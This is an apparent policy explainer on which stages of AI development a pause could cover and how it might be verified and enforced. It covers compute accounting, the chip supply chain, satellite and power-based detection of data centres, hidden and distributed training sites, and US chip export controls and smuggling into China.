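# Which stages of AI development can be paused, and how a pause could be verified

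## What are the stages of AI development, and what would it mean to pause one?

A pause on AI development halts part of the work of making AI systems more capable, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Campaigners have asked companies to pause voluntarily, some companies have announced pauses, and researchers have drafted treaties under which rival states would halt together. These pauses and proposals differ widely in which work would stop. Developers build a modern AI model in stages, over months. If a company stopped only its large training runs, it could still improve the models it already has. It could also keep training new models under a pause that covered only public releases.

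### From first experiment to public release

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published the data, code, saved versions and timings of its Olmo 3 models. This makes them an unusually complete example, since the large companies disclose far less. The biggest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is small compared with the leading commercial systems.

Development begins with small experiments. Researchers try out data mixtures, settings and changes to the training algorithm on models that are cheap to train, then apply what helps to the expensive one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes testing data choices on models with up to one billion weights, trained on up to 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the large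 model.

In pre-training, the next stage, the model processes trillions of tokens, predicting each one from those before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short extra rounds, one on more carefully chosen data and one on long documents, brought the total to about 47 days. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

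Post-training turns the base model into one people can use. The team first fine-tuned it on worked examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then applied reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. These three steps took about nine days, much of it spent on repeated trials to find good settings. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on only 224 chips. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, is now the family's flagship.

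A company can also use a model internally, before or instead of releasing it, to write code, produce training data or run experiments. The last stage is public release. The company can either keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download, as the Allen Institute did.

| Stage | What it needs | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Skilled researchers, data, a few chips at a time | Code, job logs, notes, sometimes a paper |
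| Pre-training | A thousand chips or many more, with fast links between them; trillions of tokens; engineers to keep the run going | Chip purchases, a large and lasting power draw, heavy traffic between chips, saved copies of the weights |
| Post-training | An existing model, chosen examples or tasks with a way to score them, anything from a few chips to thousands | Training logs, sets of examples and scores, new versions of the weights |
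| Internal deployment | A finished or nearly finished model, chips to run it, staff who use it | Usage logs and the knowledge of employees |
| Public release | A finished model, and chips to run it if the company hosts it | The product or the downloadable file itself |

Some of these traces are physical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt, lists power draw and the high bandwidth that chips need to work together on a large run in its *Summary* of methods for verifying AI agreements. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimate in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model consumed 1,423 megawatt-hours, an average of about 1.3 megawatts for a month and a half. Records of internal deployment stay inside the company, and an outsider needs permission, a legal power or an informant to read them.

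### Compute, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Compute is the processing power that all these stages consume, and specialised chips supply almost all of it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, uses the common rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

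For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for H100-class chips. Real runs fall well short of the peak. Ettinger and colleagues reached about 41% of it, so each chip performed roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. At that rate, the run should have needed about 30,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 1,024 chips. It took about a third longer, partly because of crashes and other engineering problems.

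H100-equivalents are a unit for counting different kinds of AI chips together. A chip that works two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5, so a data center with 1,000 of them has 2,500 H100-equivalents. The unit measures how much hardware there is, whereas FLOP measure how much computation it has done. A hundred H100s could in principle perform the same 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten months that 1,024 of them perform in one.

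By the same arithmetic, training a model with one billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single server with eight H100s could finish in about two days. Together, however, such experiments can use a lot of compute. Morrison and colleagues found that development work (searches for good settings, comparisons and failed runs) took 82% of the 8.34 million chip-hours behind the Olmo 3 family. That figure includes trials at every stage of training.

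Companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which cover slightly later periods, are 12.3% and 22.6%. Final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

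The sums involved range from millions to tens of billions of dollars. Ettinger and colleagues calculate that the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their reasoning model cost $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

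### Why the stages run together

MIRI notes that most chips that run AI models can also train them. A rival state therefore has little reason to believe a company that says it uses a data centre only to serve customers, unless the state can check.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary even harder to draw, because much of it is inference, which means running a model to produce outputs without changing its weights. In each round, the current model generates a batch of attempts, a checker scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights and sends the new version to the chips that generate the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70% to over 90% of each round's time. In the paper's own tests, which involved shorter answers, the share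 was 49% to 58%.

The chips that generate attempts run the same kind of software that companies use to serve customers. Morrison and colleagues call this part of the process "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generation used 87% of the energy of the post-training specific to that model, while the training chips stood idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for attempts to arrive. Unlike answers to customers, these attempts come back as data and change the model's weights.

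Post-training has grown quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was pre-trained for 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, then trained with reinforcement learning for about four weeks on about 10,500. For each chip that trained the model during reinforcement learning, between four and five others generated attempts for it to learn from. If all the chips ran throughout, reinforcement learning took about twice as much chip-time as pre-training. Post-training the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model had taken only about a twelfth as many chip-hours as training its base model.

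For the same reason, the size of the final training run has become a weaker guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although total development compute probably rose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

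### A pause, its verification and its enforcement

A pause is a commitment that sets out who will stop which activity, and until when. Verification is how others check whether they have stopped. Enforcement compels unwilling parties to stop, or penalises them for continuing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would read digital records, question employees and examine hardware, and treats the policies that governments could then enforce as a further step. An inspector may find a forbidden training run but have no power to stop it, and a government that threatens heavy penalties may be unable to tell who has broken the rules.

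How a pause can be enforced and verified depends largely on who commits to it. A company that pauses voluntarily can act at once, but it can also resume at will, and outsiders know mainly what it chooses to disclose. A government can enforce a national ban through courts, regulators and legal powers to enter premises, but only within its borders. Under a treaty between rivals, each state must show others that distrust it that it is complying, often without revealing its code, weights or training data, and no international police force can compel it to comply. A state can also hide violations far more easily than a company can. MIRI considers some of the tools for checking treaties excessive for domestic use, because domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law.

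### Observability, enforcement and leakage

Pauses at different stages can be compared on observability, enforceability and leakage. Observability is how easily outsiders can tell whether an activity is taking place, whether from physical signs, written records or the accounts of people involved. Enforceability is whether anyone has the power to stop the activity, such as a supplier who can withhold chips or a regulator who can close a site. Leakage is capability growth that continues during the pause, either through activities the rules don't cover or through projects that developers hide from the verifying body.

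A stage can meet one criterion for a pause and fail another. For example, everyone can see that a company has published a model's weights, but nobody can recall them afterwards. A company's managers could quickly halt its small experiments, but outsiders might never know whether they had. Even a pause that is easy to see and enforce may achieve little if developers can make the same progress at a stage that isn't paused.

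### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause came before reinforcement learning took up so much of development. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

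The requested pause would have let most AI work continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not seek to ban all AI research and development, or the use of systems already on the market. The letter encouraged developers to make existing state-of-the-art systems more accurate, safe and trustworthy, and much of that work happens in post-training. Allowing post-training to continue mattered less in 2023 than it would now, because most improvement then came from larger models and more pre-training.

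The letter also did not say how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's staff later suggested that a training run's total compute could serve as a proxy, and that a pause might apply above some threshold, which they did not specify. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how verification would work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and added that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A lab between two large training runs looks much like a lab that has paused, so some companies could have complied with a six-month pause without changing their plans.

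No general pause followed. As the six months ran out, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said that the companies acknowledged massive risks but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how a slowdown might occur (Future of Life Institute, 2023). A year after the open letter was published, Aguirre still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race" in *The Pause Letter* (2024). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

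That year the institute also issued a new statement, which over 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety reported on it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement doesn't specify which activities would have to stop to prevent superintelligence.

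## Can the world's AI chips be found and counted?

Developers need chips for any activity a pause might forbid, and chips are much easier to find than the other inputs. Algorithms and data are files, and researchers' skill isn't physically visible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes data centres and chips as the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Very few companies can make chips good enough to train a leading model, so inspectors could start counting at the factory.

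### A supply chain with few firms

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die is the piece of silicon that performs the arithmetic, and the high-bandwidth memory beside it supplies data fast enough to keep it in use. Advanced packaging mounts both on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies and packages the chips, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced logic production. The most advanced logic dies also require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines.

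Advanced packaging plants are better places to count AI chips than the factories that make the logic. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic goes into phones, PCs and other products, while almost all the chips an inspector would count at an advanced packaging plant are AI chips.

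China is building its own chip supply chain because US export rules restrict what it can buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, and Chinese firms are unlikely to produce their own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Even so, one year of Huawei's output could fill eight data centres of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so a worldwide count would need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

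### Three tasks for an inspectorate

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split chip control into three tasks. Inspectors must track new chips so that none goes missing after production, find existing chips, and make sure that known chips stay within the rules.

Inspectors would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would shut any factory where inspectors could not do this. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt production, which would mean closing only a handful of plants. To keep known chips within the rules, inspectors would use cameras, site visits and measurements of power and network traffic. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power to the whole site.

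Koopmanschap and Barten expect both tasks to remain manageable even if a treaty has to cover smaller and smaller amounts of compute, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. Finding existing chips would get harder, because a small data centre is harder to tell from an ordinary building than a large one, and there are many more buildings to check. They conclude that verification would fail first at this step.

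The paper considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. A state could therefore defeat the two easier tasks without hiding anything, by refusing to let inspectors into its factories. The paper also doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, and it covers only specialised AI chips, not gaming chips or ordinary processors.

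The tasks also depend on one another. Once every new chip is registered, the search for existing chips has to be done only once, at the start of an agreement, because nobody can add to a hidden stock. Opening the register early would make that search smaller. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in the past twelve months account for about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, so a register opened a year before a pause would record more than half of the total as it left the factory.

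Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. This is partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, so a site's size is becoming a poorer guide to which training runs it can contribute to. They describe two ways to track chips. Inspectors can visit sites, count the chips and install cameras, which they could begin doing immediately if states let them in. Alternatively, servers around the world can send messages to a chip and use its reply times to limit how far it can be from each server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Today's chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent that.

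### How many chips outsiders can account for today

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips now. The best public substitute comes from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figure of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers.

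Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government could therefore learn about most of this compute by questioning five American companies.

These figures are uncertain and incomplete. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the database covers only the five largest chip designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them. It also leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so some chips it lists under other owners may be in China.

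Far fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of computing power in identified data centres at 15%, which comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) and its coverage of 13 large American sites. Because this is a share of computing power, multiplying it by 20.2 million doesn't give a number of chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

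A small research group reached the 46% figure using purchased satellite images and public documents, without any power to enter buildings. Governments could surely do better. But most of the sites are in the United States, and their owners had announced many of them, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the same methods would find a site that a state wanted to keep secret.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

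Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

A search usually begins with a written clue. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers scanned images of the county and found a large area of cleared land. They recognised the design of the buildings on it from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

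The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can hold. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Elsewhere, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figures they could find. The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page uses satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips.

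Satellite images can also help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with public statements about them. The visible construction did not always match what the companies had said.

All these signs fade as a site gets smaller. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who allow about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. The top row also draws on Epoch AI's description of large sites and on a higher power estimate from Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

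| H100-equivalents | Power draw | What shows from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Many large cooling units, rows of generators, a substation | Very little, once all the signs appear together |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a fairly small building | By power draw: cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chip factories |
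| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial premises |

Data centres become harder to identify from above just below 10 megawatts, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, the towers mostly stand beside very large buildings. Among commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres, 43% have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so cooling towers beside it look out of place. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use the same chillers as a hospital, so an analyst cannot identify the site by looking at its roof.

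Electricity records can help inspectors find large data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt load, but it would have to distinguish the data centre from other round-the-clock users. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts within a few years. Visiting every site above 0.1 megawatts would take much more work, and that estimate includes only buildings already identified as data centres.

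The methods also differ in how much help they need from the country under inspection. Any state with satellites can photograph another's territory. Aircraft and drones get closer, but they need permission to fly and still show only the outside of a building. Getting electricity records requires the local utility's cooperation, which a government hiding something could block.

### The evidence for the 10-megawatt line

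The claim that satellite images can be used to find data centres above 10 megawatts, but not smaller ones, rests mainly on one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

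The classifier's estimated limit is based on only four misses, none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. In a search of a whole country, even a low rate of such errors would mean inspecting thousands of buildings that aren't data centres.

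Evidence from Epoch AI suggests that the line may be too optimistic in practice. Its researchers warn that they could miss many data centres below 100 megawatts because nobody has reported on them. A 100-megawatt site is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to succeed. They also describe a standard Amazon building that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, which are the feature that analysts look for. They expect this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

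Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site's heat and power, but chips differ widely in how much computing they do with the same power. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts for each. At Huawei's Horinger site, the figure is 2.1 kilowatts. A 10-megawatt site would therefore hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips, but nearly 12,000 with the chips in Colossus 2. As chips become more efficient, sites too small for analysts to detect will be able to hold more computing.

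### Deliberately hidden sites

Everything so far assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. A state that wants to hide one can disguise it as another kind of industrial building or put it underground, and can generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain. Even at the low end, 10,000 H100s could repeat the pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in about three days.

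They also try to estimate how large a hidden site could be. Researchers could probably trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for, so no hidden site could have more than that. This limit isn't very reassuring, because Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre by computing power, has about the same number of H100-equivalents.

Teague and colleagues judged data centres on the seabed a less likely way to hide chips than underground or disguised sites on land. They found that a seabed project would be most visible during construction and maintenance, when it would need specialised shipyards and vessels. Construction on land is also visible, and Epoch AI can often date the clearing of the ground and the completion of each roof from free, low-resolution images. An archive of old images could therefore help inspectors find a building that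 looks unremarkable today.

Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers' records could also reveal undeclared data centres, because these contain many specialised components besides chips. They also suggest checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. Some sensors can detect the vibration of underground cooling machinery, but only from nearby, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion about a particular place but not to search a whole country.

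### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

A large data centre is hard to keep secret partly because so many people work on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's researchers, mentions AI researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Big training runs also need frequent repairs. Teague and colleagues note that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

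The draft treaty would protect and encourage people who report hidden chips. Scher and colleagues argue that states would sign it only if fear of AI were widespread, and that some people inside a secret project would then share that fear and come forward. This is plausible for a company but less convincing for a military programme that picks its staff for loyalty and tells them a rival is cheating too.

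Intelligence services would probably start with people rather than buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that they first identify the individuals and organisations most likely to continue forbidden work, then monitor them through informants, intercepted communications and financial records of hiring or chip rentals. Agencies have searched for secret weapons programmes in similar ways. According to the paper, AI research would probably be harder to detect than those programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and little else that is visible.

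Public information isn't enough to judge how small a site these services could find. Smaller sites have fewer employees and suppliers, so this kind of evidence gets scarcer at the same sizes where satellite images stop helping. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect a combination of methods to do better than any single one, since a building that looks ordinary may use a suspicious amount of power. They don't discuss what governments would do once someone finds a hidden site, or whether the likely response would deter anyone.

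### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also avoid having a large site. MIRI's draft treaty requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a secret project that spreads its chips over thousands of sites, keeping each one below that limit. Each group of chips would process its own share of the data and exchange updates with the others over the internet. The treaty forbids this, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors who found one group would have trouble proving that it belonged to a network.

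MIRI built a simulator to estimate how well such networks could train a model, and proposed a second limit. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to be registered. By MIRI's estimate, this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried, so these figures could change.

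Satellites would not help find such a network, since 16 H100s draw about as much power as a few homes at peak use. MIRI relies instead on the initial count of chips and on people reporting the network. Technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report it. The United States and China could also demand inspections of suspect sites, and finding one site might lead to the others. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that the network would stay secret.

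That confidence assumes governments have already located a very large share of existing chips. Ten thousand groups of 16 chips would total 160,000, far fewer than the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for today.

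## What do chip export controls show about enforcement?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines in order to limit how much AI compute China can obtain. No government has tried to cap compute worldwide, so these export controls are the closest thing to a real test of enforcing a pause through hardware. They are a hard test because China has money and skilled engineers, and its government never agreed to the limits.

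### The rules since 2022

Under US export controls, a company that wants to sell a restricted product to China must apply for a licence from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. The earliest restrictions covered chipmaking machines and particular firms, such as Huawei, which the department listed in 2019. In October 2022, the department extended the restrictions to all chips above certain performance levels.

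Nvidia responded by designing chips to fit the rules. The 2022 limits applied only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold China the A800 and H800. The department extended the limits to such chips in October 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has plenty of fast memory, so it runs finished models well. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the department restricted them in April 2025.

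The US government lifted that restriction after three months, in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. The Biden administration's much broader AI Diffusion Framework, published in January 2025, would have regulated chip sales to most of the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the policy's rules on who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that same year, before it fully took effect.

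The US government now decides case by case whether Nvidia may sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast at arithmetic as the H20. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of anything this policy allows. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia might make for the Chinese market, would exceed the performance thresholds more than 18 times over. A training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, Nvidia's leading chips at the time. The published thresholds are a poor guide to what China can buy, because the government can license chips far above them.

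### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. The first method starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists allege left legitimate supply chains. The researchers lowered this figure to allow for false or overstated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each probably handles, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. It gave about 700,000.

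The two results are close, but both rest on guesses about undetected smuggling. For the first method, the researchers assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total varies eightfold across that range.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Press investigations found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and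 some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

Much of the trade is smaller, and it is fairly open because selling these chips is legal inside China. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found records of Chinese public universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts.

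Customs records also suggest large-scale chip smuggling into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024. The two 2024 estimates are similar, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI based part of its method on the CNAS model. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of chips in the few months when the H20 was restricted.

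### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can train models on chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance have moved AI training to data centres abroad, which typically use Nvidia H100 and A100-family chips. According to TechSpot, US rules bar the sale of such chips to China but don't stop a data centre operator in a permitted country from buying them and renting them to Chinese customers. The AI Diffusion Framework would have treated this kind of leasing as a violation.

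Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, since renting them is generally legal. Its figures therefore understate how much compute Chinese developers can use.

Chinese firms can also rent chips inside the United States, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a second gap. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would close both gaps by counting remote access to compute as an export. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers and end users were, and could face civil or criminal penalties if they did not. Carnegie supports closing both gaps together, because banning rentals only from foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones.

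Access to rented chips is easier to control than access to smuggled ones, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, while smuggled chips are beyond the reach of American officials. A ban on renting would remove a legal source of compute, but it might also push some buyers towards smugglers. Anyone designing a pause that allowed some uses of compute and forbade others would face the same choice about whether to ban renting.

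### Checking where a chip is

Most of the diverted chips passed through a company that was allowed to buy them. To catch this, the seller or a regulator would need to know where the chips went after delivery. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to find out. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips.

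Company statements are the weakest of these options. In the Supermicro case, the accused worked for the manufacturer and allegedly directed the front company's orders, so false paperwork could have come from both sides of the sale. Inspections are more reliable but slow, and they show only where the chips were on the day of the visit.

Location signals would use the reply-time method that Scher and Thiergart described. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose that a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip registered in Malaysia and receives a signed reply four milliseconds later. The signal has travelled there and back, so:

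maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2 = 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres

The chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. Signals travel through real networks more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometres. Delays can only make a chip look farther away, so a chip on a poor connection may fail the test even if it is in the right place. The result is also only as trustworthy as the chip's protection of its signing key.

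A chip that is not connected to the internet will not reply. The exporter would then know that the chip was unaccounted for, though not where it had gone, and could refuse to sell that customer more chips. If such checks had covered all of Megaspeed's chips, Nvidia might have noticed a shortfall of 50,000 long before anyone visited the sites.

The industry has questioned whether this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

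The bill is not yet law. In November, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, had it added to the Senate's version of the defence bill in July.

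Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass them.

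### How much compute China has

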